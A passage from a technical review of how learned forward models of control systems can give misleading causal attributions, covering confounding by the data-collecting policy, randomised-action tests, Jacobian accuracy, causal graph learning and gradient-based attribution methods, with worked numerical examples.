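| s' = s + a | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| s' = −a | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The braking operator caused the same problem for the cart. The rule s' = (0.5 + 0.5c)s + ca matches the recordings for any number c, and its derivative with respect to the action is c.

The learned derivative with respect to the action depends on incidental choices. A linear model that starts with coefficients of zero and learns by gradient descent ends up with the smallest coefficients that fit, which gives s' = 0.4s − 0.2a. Rescaling the state and the action to equal variance before training gives s' = 0.25s − 0.5a in the original units. Predicting the change in state instead, without rescaling, gives a derivative of +0.2. The true derivative is 1, so none of the three is close, and two have the wrong sign.

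The rule s' = 0.5s correctly describes the system and its policy running together. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a joint model from a model of the environment, which covers any action. The joint model can be far simpler. In the paper's example, a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, but a finite number is enough once a fixed controller chooses the actions. A compact representation learned from recorded behaviour may therefore describe only the joint system.

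*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) found signs of this in trained world models by changing the action while holding the state fixed and measuring how much the prediction changed. In one task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The expert nearly always heads towards the block when it is far away, and the predictions responded less to the action in those states. A model trained on Push-T failed at a task that only required steering around the block. Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity isn't necessarily an error. In open space, though, a step should move the agent equally far wherever the block is.

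Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, describe a video model that showed the task going well regardless of the commanded action. They trace the failure to how much the actions in a dataset reveal about the next state once the current state is known. They prove that this quantity limits how much seeing the action can improve a model's predictions on the same distribution of states and actions. For the policy a = −0.5s, the limit is zero because the state already reveals the action. A model could still be right about other actions, since the true rule also fits the recordings. Someone who knew the physics might choose that rule, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

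The same ambiguity makes failures hard to diagnose. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that recordings of an agent's behaviour can't always show whether its forward model or its decision rule caused a failure, even with unlimited episodes. The model may be exact for every action the agent took but wrong about those it never tried.

### A hidden cause of the action and the outcome

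Varied actions aren't enough to separate effects from coincidence if a hidden cause produces part of the variation. Suppose a hidden cause C has a variance of 1, and each value of C is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise. At every step, the action equals C plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and a distractor equals C plus separate noise of the same variance. The action has no effect on the distractor.

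A model that predicts the next distractor from the action alone learns a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the action, which is 0.95 / 1.25 = 0.76. Adding the current distractor as an input reduces this slope to 0.42, although the action's true effect is 0. The two inputs measure C equally well, so both get the same coefficient b, where 1.25b + b = 0.95.

The error remains because the current distractor is only a noisy reading of C, so the action still adds information about C. Even with the distractor's entire history as input, the slope would fall only to 0.29. More recordings would make these estimates more precise without bringing them closer to zero. Testing the model on similar recordings wouldn't expose the error, because the action does help to predict the distractor in those recordings.

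*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that hidden causes can arise when the agent that collected the data had sensors the learner lacks. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, explain that ordinary model learning then fails to recover the effects of interventions. They correct the expected rewards using proxy variables, observed quantities that carry information about the hidden cause. But their transition model still averages over the recorded behaviour, so the correction probably wouldn't help with an attribution map of the next state.

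### When the policy sees more than the model

An analyst can also hide a cause by leaving a variable out of the model. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that any information about the environment that the policy uses but the model lacks acts as a confounder.

In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns nothing. Hugging whichever bear turns up would therefore earn 0.25 on average. Suppose a model receives the actions but not the type of bear as input, and is trained on data from an agent that usually hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. Hugs in these data earn almost 1 on average, so the model overestimates the value of visiting the forest. If staying at home earns 0.6,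 a planner using the model will choose the forest, where even the best policy earns only 0.5 on average.

Anyone who uses attribution to shrink the state risks removing a variable that guided the actions, which could turn that variable into a confounder for the next model. In the arm study, removing the cube's colour would have been harmless, because colour didn't guide the arm.

Rezende and colleagues suggest logging the action that the policy intended, before random exploration changes it, and giving the model both the intended and the executed action. The two then differ only by chance. Suppose that, in the example with the hidden cause C, the original action is the intended one and independent noise is added before it is executed. Given enough data, a linear model with both actions as inputs will learn a slope of zero for the executed action. If the intended action were not logged, noise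 with a variance of 1 would only reduce the slope from 0.42 to 0.13.

In the experiments, the corrected model solved the version of the bear task that includes the option of staying at home, while the uncorrected model failed. The corrected model also scored higher in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on one of two sides, it correctly predicted food about half the time, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often.

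The correction requires some exploration after every intended action and access to the policy's output before exploration. A human operator provides no record of that output. The correction also covers only changes of policy, not other interventions in the environment.

### Randomising the actions

Liu and colleagues need no log because they replace the policy altogether. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, tests for each variable whether the agent's actions can affect it.

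The method records 80 runs of 200 steps each in which a simple policy produces wave-like actions with weak feedback from the state, and 80 more in which every action is drawn uniformly at random. For each run and variable, it computes the average absolute change over 1, 5 and 10 steps, then uses a t-test to compare these averages between the two sets. Corrections for multiple testing limit false alarms. A variable that the actions can't affect behaves the same way in both sets, even if it normally tracks the actions closely. Collecting and testing the 32,000 steps takes two to three minutes on one processor core.

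Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with between 5 and 24 true state variables, and added distractors to each. Some distractors wander or oscillate on their own. Others match the scale and rhythm of real joint readings. A few drift with the time elapsed in the episode, much as a walking robot's reward rises as it starts moving. The easy setting has six distractors, all wandering or oscillating, while the medium and hard settings have 50 and 100 distractors of every kind.

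Each selection's F1 score combines the share of selected variables that are real with the share of real variables that were selected, and a perfect selection scores 1. The randomised test averaged 0.95 over 12 combinations of task and difficulty. In 11 of them, agents trained on its selections did about as well as agents given exactly the real variables.

Their derivative ranking had an F1 of only 0.44 to 0.50. It came from a forward model trained on 40,000 transitions without randomised actions. The returns below are for 50 distractors.

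| Task | All variables | Derivative ranking | Randomised test | True variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 725 | 56 | 834 | 821 |
| Finger spin | 365 | 62 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Reacher (hard) | 12 | 5 | 929 | 925 |

Selecting variables by the derivative ranking never worked better than making no selection, and on the cart-pole task it worked far worse, presumably because it discarded variables the agent needed. We can learn little about selection from the hopper results, since even agents with the right variables failed.

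### How much of the failure is confounding?

Liu and colleagues ran a test with a hidden common cause whose persistence was 0.95, as in the worked example. They varied whether it influenced the actions, 12 extra distractors, both or neither. The table gives the average F1 over three tasks.

| Method | Neither | Actions only | Distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised test | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
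| Inverse dynamics | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Statistical dependence | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Derivative ranking | 0.563 | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.457 |

The hidden cause is a confounder only in the last column, where selection by statistical dependence scores far lower and the randomised test is unaffected. The derivative ranking is poor even without a confounder. With one, it falls 0.543 short of a perfect score, and removing the confounder raises its score by 0.106, about a fifth of the shortfall.

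The results for the running robot fit the explanation suggested by the cart results, that one-step derivatives miss positions. With the confounder present, the ranking selected nine true variables and eight distractors in each of five runs. The robot's state consists of nine velocities and eight positions and angles, so the ranking may have found all the velocities and missed all the positions and angles. Because the ranking had to select 17 variables, distractors would then have filled the other eight places even without a confounder.

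This is a conjecture, since Liu and colleagues report how many variables the ranking got right but not which ones. It also can't be the full explanation, because on the walking task the ranking found only about seven of the 24 true variables, although nine of the 24 are velocities.

The inverse dynamics score gives the idea some support. This method predicts an action from observations three steps apart and ranks each variable by how much the prediction worsens without it. It scored 0.870 with no confounder, perhaps because positions have time to respond over three steps. But the method also differs from the derivative ranking in other ways that could explain the score.

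Units may also matter, as they do in an attribution map. If a distractor has a wide range, a small error in the model can make its derivative larger than that of a real joint angle. The description of the baseline doesn't mention rescaling. The network may also have learned inaccurate derivatives for reasons unrelated to confounding.

Training the forward model on the recordings with random actions would best separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this. The derivative ranking and the randomised test differ in both data and method, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 5 and 929 is due to each. They also didn't try derivatives over five or ten steps, or other attribution methods such as Shapley values.

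The strong result for statistical dependence is also puzzling, because in the main experiments the same measure gave the walking agent a return of only 129 with 50 distractors, compared with 785 with the true variables. Perhaps the recordings differed.

### What the randomised test misses

The randomised test measures how much a variable moves, so it can miss an action that changes only the variable's average level. Liu and colleagues added six such variables to each of three tasks, and the test detected at most 7 per cent of them on average. When they added a second test that compares average levels, the two tests together detected all of them, and the overall F1 rose from 0.64–0.85 to 0.93–0.97. They recommend using both tests when researchers don't know how the actions might affect each variable.

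The test is otherwise sensitive enough to find variables that owed only about 5 per cent of their variance to the actions. But it missed a quarter of the true variables on the hopper task, where some respond weakly. In the confounding experiment, 8.7 per cent of the variables it selected were distractors, above the target of 5 per cent. A stricter correction removed these false alarms but reduced the share of true variables found by two percentage points.

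Local dependencies are a harder problem. If a robot arm moves at random and never touches the cube, the test will indicate that the arm can't affect it. Starting some recordings with the arm next to the cube would help, but the analyst has to know that contact matters. The test also gives only a yes or no for each variable. An attribution map should also show which action has the effect, and the effect's size and direction, so the analyst still needs a forward model trained on suitable data.

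### How much randomness a system can afford

Fully random actions break the link between actions and hidden causes, but they are often impractical. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overriding the controller on real hardware requires a procedure for exploring safely. Random actions also rarely reach interesting states in a complex environment, and Rezende and colleagues warn that using them would require an enormous amount of data.

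Adding a little noise to a competent policy is usually safer, but smaller noise requires more data. If noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to the earlier policy a = −0.5s, and the outcome has random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the estimated action effect over n transitions is about 0.1/(σ√n). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100 transitions if σ is 0.1, but 10,000 if σ is 0.01. Small noise also reveals only what happens near the policy's usual actions.

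*World Action Planner* (2026) uses a version of this remedy with two levels of noise. For each robot task, it includes 40 recordings of clean demonstrations, 40 with noise of standard deviation 0.08 and 20 with noise of standard deviation 0.16. The stronger noise affects only the gripper's target position, not its orientation, so a score for a rotation command would depend on the weaker noise.

In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) measured how noise in the training data changes a model's predictions of the effects of actions. They retrained the dynamics part of an existing world model on 100,000 interactions from an expert, from the expert with added noise, or from a uniform grid over the workspace. They then changed one action in a simulator, starting from the same state, and compared the true change in outcome with the predicted change.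 A score of 0 is perfect, and a model that ignores the change in action scores 1.

Five steps after the changed action, noise reduced the error from 0.72 to 0.62 on a pushing task and from 1.39 to 0.75 on a peg-insertion task. After one step, noise also reduced the error on the peg task but raised it from 0.76 to 1.31 on the pushing task. The one-step result matters for attribution because many attribution maps describe a single step. Part of the error comes from converting the model's internal variables into positions, which would give an error of 0.58 even if the predictions were perfect. The grid data did worst at both horizons, probably because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover the workspace. The test was also somewhat unfair to the grid data because the starting states came from a trained agent's behaviour.

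Bateman and colleagues compared several ways to widen coverage. In a small grid world where recordings could start anywhere, random actions worked best, but they did much worse from a fixed starting point. For Push-T, the researchers trained a policy to seek out transitions whose outcome reveals the action better than the existing data would, with a bonus for states that the data rarely cover. They then scored video models by how well the predicted images placed the robot's tip and the block, on the behaviour of a weak agent. The scores were:

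- 0.20 with 3,000 expert episodes
- 0.22 with 300,000 expert episodes
- 0.27 with 3,000 episodes that included recoveries from mistakes
- 0.34 with 3,000 expert episodes plus 500 from the exploring policy

When the agent instead pushed the block away from its target, the exploring policy's data helped less. The model scored 0.17 with it, compared with 0.20 with 300,000 expert episodes and 0.23 with the recovery data. The best data therefore depend on which actions the analyst wants to study. Recoveries are an easy way to add variety, though all of these experiments were in simulation.

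Nam and colleagues point out that if each variable depends on only a few inputs, the data need to cover only combinations of those inputs, not of the whole state. To learn how a push changes the cart's velocity, a model needs data on different pushes at different velocities, but not at every brightness of the lamp. But it must still learn to ignore the lamp, and contact makes the task harder because it changes which inputs matter. Even when Nam and colleagues gave models the true state instead of images, prediction errors rose on new tasks involving contact, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

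Better data may also fail to change what a large video model represents internally. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) mixes expert recordings with perturbed actions, replays from other states and a broad range of feasible movements, but notes that coverage alone doesn't ensure the model's features encode how actions move the robot. During training, it therefore adds a separate network that predicts how the robot's arms move from those features.

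## Training a model whose derivatives match the real system

Even with well-chosen data, a forward model can predict accurately and still have the wrong derivatives, as the cart model with a ripple did. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1.

A smoother prediction error distorts the model's derivatives less. If the error never exceeds ε in size and its second derivative never exceeds M, a classical inequality limits the error in the slope to √(2εM). For the ripple above, M is 100 and the limit is 1.4. If M were 1, the limit would be 0.14. For a fixed M, making the limit ten times smaller requires predictions that are a hundred times more accurate. But nobody knows M for a trained network, and a test error is an average over recorded states rather than a maximum over all possible ones. A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate derivatives,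 and researchers have to measure derivative errors on systems whose Jacobians they know.

### The true Jacobians of simulated robots

*Dynamic Sparsity* takes its Jacobians from the simulator itself, across eight control tasks. The researchers recorded a million steps per task from trained agents with some added noise, and counted the Jacobian entries that were zero in every sample.

| Task | State variables | State entries that were always zero |
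|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.7%) |
| Cheetah, walker | 18 each | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| Cart-pole, ball in cup, two finger tasks | 4 to 8 | 0 |

Most of these counts can be explained if a few variables influence only their own next values. For example, how far the cheetah has run makes no difference to how its legs move. One such variable among 18 would produce 17 zeros, one among 4 would produce 3, and two among 16, such as the swimmer's two coordinates, would produce 30. The cart-pole task doesn't fit this explanation, since the cart's position shouldn't matter on an open track either. If the explanation is right, the zeros arise because physics is the same everywhere on the track. They don't separate one part of the robot from another, because a torque at one joint of a connected body accelerates the rest of it.

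No action entry was always zero in any task, whereas in the running example the push has zero effect on the cart's next position. That zero depends on how the equations advance time. Many physics simulators compute the new velocity first and use it to update the position. For the cart, this gives x' = x + 0.1v + 0.01u, which changes the zero to 0.01. Positions in simulated tasks like those of Liu and colleagues therefore probably have small but nonzero one-step derivatives with respect to the action. A derivative ranking could still place them below distractors.

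Many other entries were zero only some of the time. There were more zeros when the finger wasn't touching the object in the finger tasks, and when the string was slack in the ball-in-cup task. These patterns usually lasted for several steps before changing. The causal graph for a single moment could have many fewer arrows than the graph for the whole recording, which would be nearly full.

### What ordinary networks learn

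The same researchers trained networks with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state. The trained networks had more near-zero derivatives than an untrained network, but far fewer than the simulator. The researchers then added the true Jacobian as a training target. Some runs penalised every difference from it, while others penalised only errors in the entries that should be zero. This raised the share of zeros, but it stayed several orders of magnitude below the true share. Prediction error barely changed, so it gave almost no indication of how well the derivatives matched.

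The researchers counted a simulator derivative as zero if it was below 10⁻¹², but a network derivative if it was below 10⁻⁶. The network's threshold was more lenient, so the difference in thresholds can't explain why the networks had fewer zeros than the simulator. But 10⁻⁶ is still strict enough that a network derivative of 0.0001 would count as an influence, although most analysts would ignore it. The networks' false effects may therefore have been too small to matter in an attribution map, even though few of their derivatives counted as zero.

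### Directions that the data don't cover

Much larger errors can arise when the recorded states all lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the state. A standard example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, meaning that small disturbances grow exponentially. Its path soon settles onto a thin, almost two-dimensional set of states, the attractor.

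Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a network on 10,000 points from one path. Its average error on 8,000 test points was below 5 per cent. They then computed its Lyapunov exponents, the long-run average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. These rates depend on the Jacobians along the path. The true exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The network got the growth rate roughly right but the rate of shrinking badly wrong. The combined error in its three exponents was 9.7, compared with 0.012 for a network also trained to match the true derivatives. Two other network designs gave the same pattern.

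The error in the exponents implies an error in the derivatives on the Jacobian's diagonal. The three exponents add up to the average sum of these diagonal entries, which for the true system is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.7, in every state. If a model has only the third exponent wrong, the sum of its diagonal entries must be wrong on average along its own path.

The data are probably part of the cause. A disturbance that pushes the system off the attractor shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size within half a unit of time, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how the system responds to one. But the data may not be the full explanation, because the model's long-run behaviour was still wrong when the training data included the approach to the attractor.

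The gap was also large for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable waves that Park and colleagues simulated with 127 variables. The best ordinary model matched only two of the first 64 exponents to within 10 per cent, while the model trained on derivatives matched more than half.

Lyapunov exponents are still an indirect test of a Jacobian, since they also depend on which states the model's path visits. In one of the test systems, the plucked tent map, a model trained on derivatives matched the true derivatives well but had the wrong exponents. Park and colleagues attribute this to the system itself, because a slightly altered version of the map can follow paths that are real but highly unusual. Correct exponents also don't prove that every entry in the Jacobian is correct, and neither does a realistic-looking simulation. A generative model that reproduced the Lorenz system's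 long-run distribution well had a lowest exponent of −11.8 instead of −14.5.

### Recovering the links in a network

Banerjee, Pathak and colleagues (2019) tested individual entries in *Using Machine Learning to Assess Short Term Causal Dependence*. They simulated 20 Lorenz systems and linked some of them, so that the y of one system influenced the x of another. The corresponding derivative was 3 if there was a link and 0 if there wasn't. They then trained a reservoir computer, a large random network in which training adjusts only the output weights, to predict the next state. They used it to estimate the average absolute derivative for each of the 380 possible links, and selected as many of the largest as there were real links.

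With 50 links and no noise, a typical run classified every pair correctly. Past about 100 links, the selections were hardly better than chance. The extra links made the network's motion simpler, which left less information in the recordings. In the extreme case, the linked systems synchronise and their variables always move together, so it's impossible to separate their effects using the recordings, as with the braking operator's speed and push. Recordings of a system that has come to rest are just as uninformative.

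Small random disturbances to the systems solved the problem. With 200 links, Banerjee and colleagues classified about half of the pairs correctly when the disturbances had a variance of 10⁻⁹, three quarters at 10⁻⁷·⁵, and all or nearly all at 10⁻⁶. Each disturbance pushes a system off its usual path, and the recordings then show how the other systems respond. Measurement noise doesn't help because it only blurs the recordings, and it made the results worse once its variance exceeded about 10⁻⁵.

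Estimating the strength of links was harder than finding them. Banerjee and colleagues linked 100 systems with strengths taken from the shades of a 100-by-100 portrait of Edward Lorenz. The portrait they reconstructed from the derivatives was recognisable, with an error of 0.37, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the average error after shuffling the true strengths.

*Machine Learning Link Inference of Noisy Delay-coupled Networks with Opto-Electronic Experimental Tests* (2020) also reports accurately recovering the links in networks of physical devices whose signals arrive with a delay. Noise within the devices could again help, as could differences between the delays.

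### When several equations fit one path

More precise measurement doesn't always settle which equation is right. Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs*, prove that several systems of equations can produce exactly the same continuous, noise-free path. For example, suppose that x and y both decay as e⁻ᵗ. Two systems fit:

- dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y
- dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = −x

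In the first system each variable influences only itself, and in the second each influences only the other. Both have two arrows and coefficients of the same size, so a preference for simple equations doesn't help us choose between them.

Aliee and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice, using a neural ODE, a network that predicts the rate of change of the state. They penalised the sum of the absolute values in the product of its weight matrices, which for a linear network is the Jacobian. On simulated linear systems with ten variables and no noise, the method got about 97 per cent of the possible arrows right. Adding measurement noise reduced this to 78 per cent, and dropping 70 per cent of the samples as well reduced it to 50 per cent, about what guessing would give.

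They also tested whether models trained on undisturbed data could predict interventions. In a three-variable linear system, the model correctly predicted that fixing one variable would leave another unaffected. In a predator–prey system, the model correctly predicted that one population would grow or decline exponentially if the other stayed constant, though the predicted numbers drifted from the true ones. These tests are useful because a model with the wrong causal links would often fail them.

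The paper's comparison of derivatives in the predator–prey model is less convincing. The rate of change of the first population, X₀, includes the term −βX₀X₁, where X₁ is the second population, so its derivative with respect to X₁ is −βX₀. The paper gives it as −βX₁ and notes that the learned derivative looks like X₁. This may just be a labeling error, but it makes the resemblance hard to interpret.

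Aliee and colleagues also applied the method to gene activity in mouse cells, where they could check the results only against existing biological knowledge. The model linked the haemoglobin genes to a known regulator, Gata1, but gave little weight to another, Gata2. The researchers suspect that the effects of Gata2 take time to appear, a delay their equations don't allow for.

### Learning the Jacobian directly

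A network can be trained to output the Jacobian directly, rather than trained to predict and then differentiated. Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) do this with JacobianODE, a method described in *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation*. They make predictions by adding up the changes that the Jacobian implies along a line from a known state to a new one.

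A network could output a matrix that isn't the Jacobian of any function. With a real Jacobian, the changes it implies in the function's output around any closed loop add up to zero, as a walker who returns to the starting point has no net gain in height. Training therefore penalises the network when the changes around a loop don't cancel. This penalty adds information about the derivatives without requiring their true values.

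Eisen and colleagues compared the method with a neural ODE and with a regression that fits a separate linear model around each state. They computed the true Jacobians from known equations. The score is the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries, averaged over test states, so lower is better. Noise levels are percentages of the average size of the data.

| System | Variables | Training noise | JacobianODE | Neural ODE | Local regression |
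|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 1% | 3.3 | 8.7 | 21.9 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 5% | 5.1 | 26.0 | 21.9 |
| Lorenz 96 | 64 | 5% | 34.0 | 45.7 | 66.3 |
| Simulated brain network | 128 | 5% | 166.8 | 294.4 | 297.6 |

The Lorenz system's Jacobian has nine entries. If the neural ODE's error of 26.0 were spread evenly over them, each would be off by 8.7. That is nearly as large as the true effect of y on the rate of change of x, which is 10. It could also easily make z appear to affect that rate, when its true effect is 0. With JacobianODE, each entry would be off by 1.7. Larger systems have more entries, so scores in different rows aren't directly comparable.

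Eisen and colleagues had trained the simulated brain network, which had a visual and a cognitive area with 64 artificial neurons each, to remember colours. JacobianODE and the neural ODE predicted its activity about equally well, although their Jacobians differed greatly. The researchers then used each Jacobian to calculate inputs to the visual area that would make the network report a particular wrong colour. JacobianODE was nearly as accurate as the true Jacobian, and the alternatives did much worse. The entries of its estimated Jacobian still contained considerable errors, so control apparently doesn't require every entry to be right.

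Some scores improved when the training data contained more noise. For the brain network, JacobianODE's error fell from 188.5 at 1 per cent noise to 166.8 at 5 per cent. This seems to conflict with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that measurement noise hurts. Eisen and colleagues think the noise exposes the model to states around the recorded path. Measurement noise carries no new information about the system, so it probably helps by making the learned function smoother.

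The method requires recordings of every variable, which is rarely possible in a real brain. The systems in these tests also ran without actions. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2024) describes a network that estimates how each point on a robot's body moves in response to a small change in each command. Several cameras film the robot while it carries out random commands, and training compares the predicted movement with the movement in the images. The training target is close to the causal effect because the commands vary at random and the cameras record the response.

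### Penalties and approximate physics

A more common remedy is to keep an ordinary network and penalise the absolute size of its derivatives, which pushes small ones to zero. ELDEN, an exploration method, uses such a penalty to find which objects affect each other. The penalty also shrinks real effects. In a linear model with independent inputs of equal variance, for example, it moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.03, a real effect of 0.1 becomes 0.07, and an effect of 0.02 disappears whether it is real or false.

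In *Dynamic Sparsity*, penalising all derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions, whereas penalising only the derivatives that should be zero didn't harm predictions. An analyst can't do this for an unknown system, because it requires knowing in advance which derivatives are zero. Eisen and colleagues' neural ODE already had a penalty on the squared size of its derivatives, but its Jacobian error was still large in most systems.

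Training on true derivatives has the same limitation, because anyone who can calculate them can already read the causal effects from the equations, without a learned model. *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes a compromise that trains on recorded transitions while keeping the model's derivatives close to those of an approximate physical model. This suits robots, because engineers usually know most of the mechanics. But any mistake in the approximate model also affects the attribution scores. If the physical model omits friction, training will pull the learned effect of friction towards zero, and the attribution map may show too little of it.

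### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. If their derivative errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by a factor of √10, or about 3. Large disagreements between the models also show which scores not to trust.

Agreement among the models is weaker evidence, because they may share an error. For example, linear models trained on the braking operator's data would all end up with nearly the same wrong coefficients if their coefficients started near zero. Ensembles can reduce errors from random ripples in the learned function, but may not reveal errors that come from the data.

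### Building the graph into the model

If a model's structure prevents an output from depending on an input, the derivative of that output with respect to that input is exactly zero. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* gives a test for which inputs to exclude. For each next-state variable, it compares predictions made from all the inputs with predictions made with one left out. If leaving out the input makes the predictions worse by more than a threshold, the model keeps that input for that variable.

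Conditional mutual information measures how much worse the predictions are without the input. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model assigns to the actual outcome with the input and the probability it assigns without it. If the outcomes follow a bell curve and omitting the input doubles their variance, the value is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. But if the input matters in only 1 per cent of transitions, for example during brief contacts, the average falls to about 0.0035, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove the arrow from the input to the outcome.

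The method trains one network per output, because training a separate network for every pair of variables would take a lot of computation. The network converts each input to a list of features and takes the largest value of each feature across the inputs. The researchers can hide an input by setting its features to minus infinity. During training they hide inputs at random, so the same network learns to predict both with and without them.

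They tested the method in a simulated chemistry task, where changing one object's colour affects others according to a known graph, and in a manipulation task with a robot arm, three cubes and three randomly moving markers. They compared the resulting graphs with those from a similar network that learns which inputs to use under a sparsity penalty.

| Task | Arrows correct, Causal Dynamics Learning | Arrows correct, sparsity penalty |
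|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, collider graph | 100% | 99.4% |
| Chemistry, chain graph | 100% | 99.7% |
| Chemistry, full graph | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% |

The manipulation task has 552 possible arrows, so even 90.2 per cent accuracy leaves about 54 mistakes. How the robot collected data made little difference. The best policy, which sought transitions that an unrestricted model predicted better than the current graph did, beat choosing skills at random by only about one percentage point.

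The built-in graph helped with unfamiliar states. All the models predicted about equally well in states like those in the training data. But when the researchers moved irrelevant objects or markers to new positions, the accuracy of models without a graph fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the harder settings, while Causal Dynamics Learning stayed about as accurate. The drop suggests that the other models had been using the irrelevant inputs, which an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed.

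The graph also gives a better rule for shrinking the state than removing every variable the actions can't affect, as Cibula and colleagues propose. Causal Dynamics Learning keeps such a variable if it influences, directly or through others, a variable the actions can affect. For example, it keeps the slope of a cart's track because the slope affects how the cart moves.

The guarantee behind the method assumes, among other things, that the state is fully observed and contains no redundant variables. If the state included the cart's position in both metres and centimetres, leaving out either one wouldn't make the predictions worse, so the test would mark both as irrelevant. The researchers give the example of a state that contains both an arm's joint angles and the position of its tip, as the state in Cibula and colleagues' arm study did. Attribution methods can't detect the influence of an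 input that the model excludes.

Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, estimate a probability for each arrow in the causal graph instead of committing to a single graph. They first train a model that can use every input, then convert its attribution scores into these probabilities. A second model draws a new graph from the probabilities each time it makes a prediction. The conversion takes a cube root, which raises the probabilities of weak effects, so an input whose score is an eighth of the largest gets a probability of one half. Even so, on a cart-pole task the method gave too low a probability to the real effect of the pole's angular velocity on the cart's velocity.

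Murillo-González and colleagues compared this model with PETS, an ensemble that uses every input. With noisy position estimates, a simulated ground vehicle completed one mission in 85.7 per cent of attempts with their model and 55.7 per cent with the ensemble. Using a single fixed graph instead of many reduced performance by 3.2 per cent on the cart-pole task and 5.8 per cent on a task where an arm pushes an object. They didn't measure derivative errors, so we can't tell from the better planning results whether the graphs also made the attribution scores more accurate. The graphs came from the first model's scores, so any mistake in those scores could carry over to the graphs.

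## Choosing an attribution method and a reference input

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction, even when the forward model is perfect. A small example shows this. A block rests at position 5 on a track. A pusher starts at position p, to the left of the block, and moves right by u. If it reaches the block, it carries the block along, so the block ends at

f(p, u) = max(5, p + u)

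Suppose a forward model has learned this function exactly. The pusher starts at p = 3 and moves by u = 3, so the block ends at 6. In the reference input, the pusher starts at 1 and doesn't move, so the block stays at 5. The output is 1 higher than the reference output, and attribution methods divide this difference between p and u in different ways.

### Gradients

Write x for the list of actual inputs, r for the reference input and f for the predicted variable. The plain gradient gives input i the score

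∂f/∂xᵢ at x

Each score is an entry of the Jacobian and needs no reference input. In the example, the pusher reaches the block, so f = p + u and both scores are 1. If the pusher started slightly further right or moved slightly further, it would push the block further by the same amount.

Gradients miss effects where the function is flat. If a wall stopped the block at 5.5, the pusher would still have moved it by 0.5, but both derivatives would be zero because a slightly longer push would change nothing. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) count this as a basic defect and require a nonzero score for a variable whenever the actual input and the reference differ only in that variable and give different outputs.

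A common variant multiplies the gradient by the change in the input:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives 2 for p and 3 for u. The scores add up to 5, although the block moved by only 1, because the formula assumes that the slope is the same from the reference to the actual input as it is at the actual input. Many analysts use gradient times input instead. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this amounts to using a reference of all zeros.

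### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

At a fraction α of the way along the line, the pusher starts at 1 + 2α, moves by 3α and reaches 1 + 5α. It touches the block only when α exceeds 0.8. Both derivatives are 0 on the first four fifths of the line and 1 on the last fifth, so their average is 0.2. The scores are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for p and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for u. Their sum is 1, which equals the actual change in the output. This equality is called completeness.

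Software approximates the integral with gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference. With only three points, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the scores for the pusher would be 0.67 and 1, and their sum of 1.67 would reveal the error. Forward models of contact may need many points, since contact can occur along only a short stretch of the line from the reference to the input.

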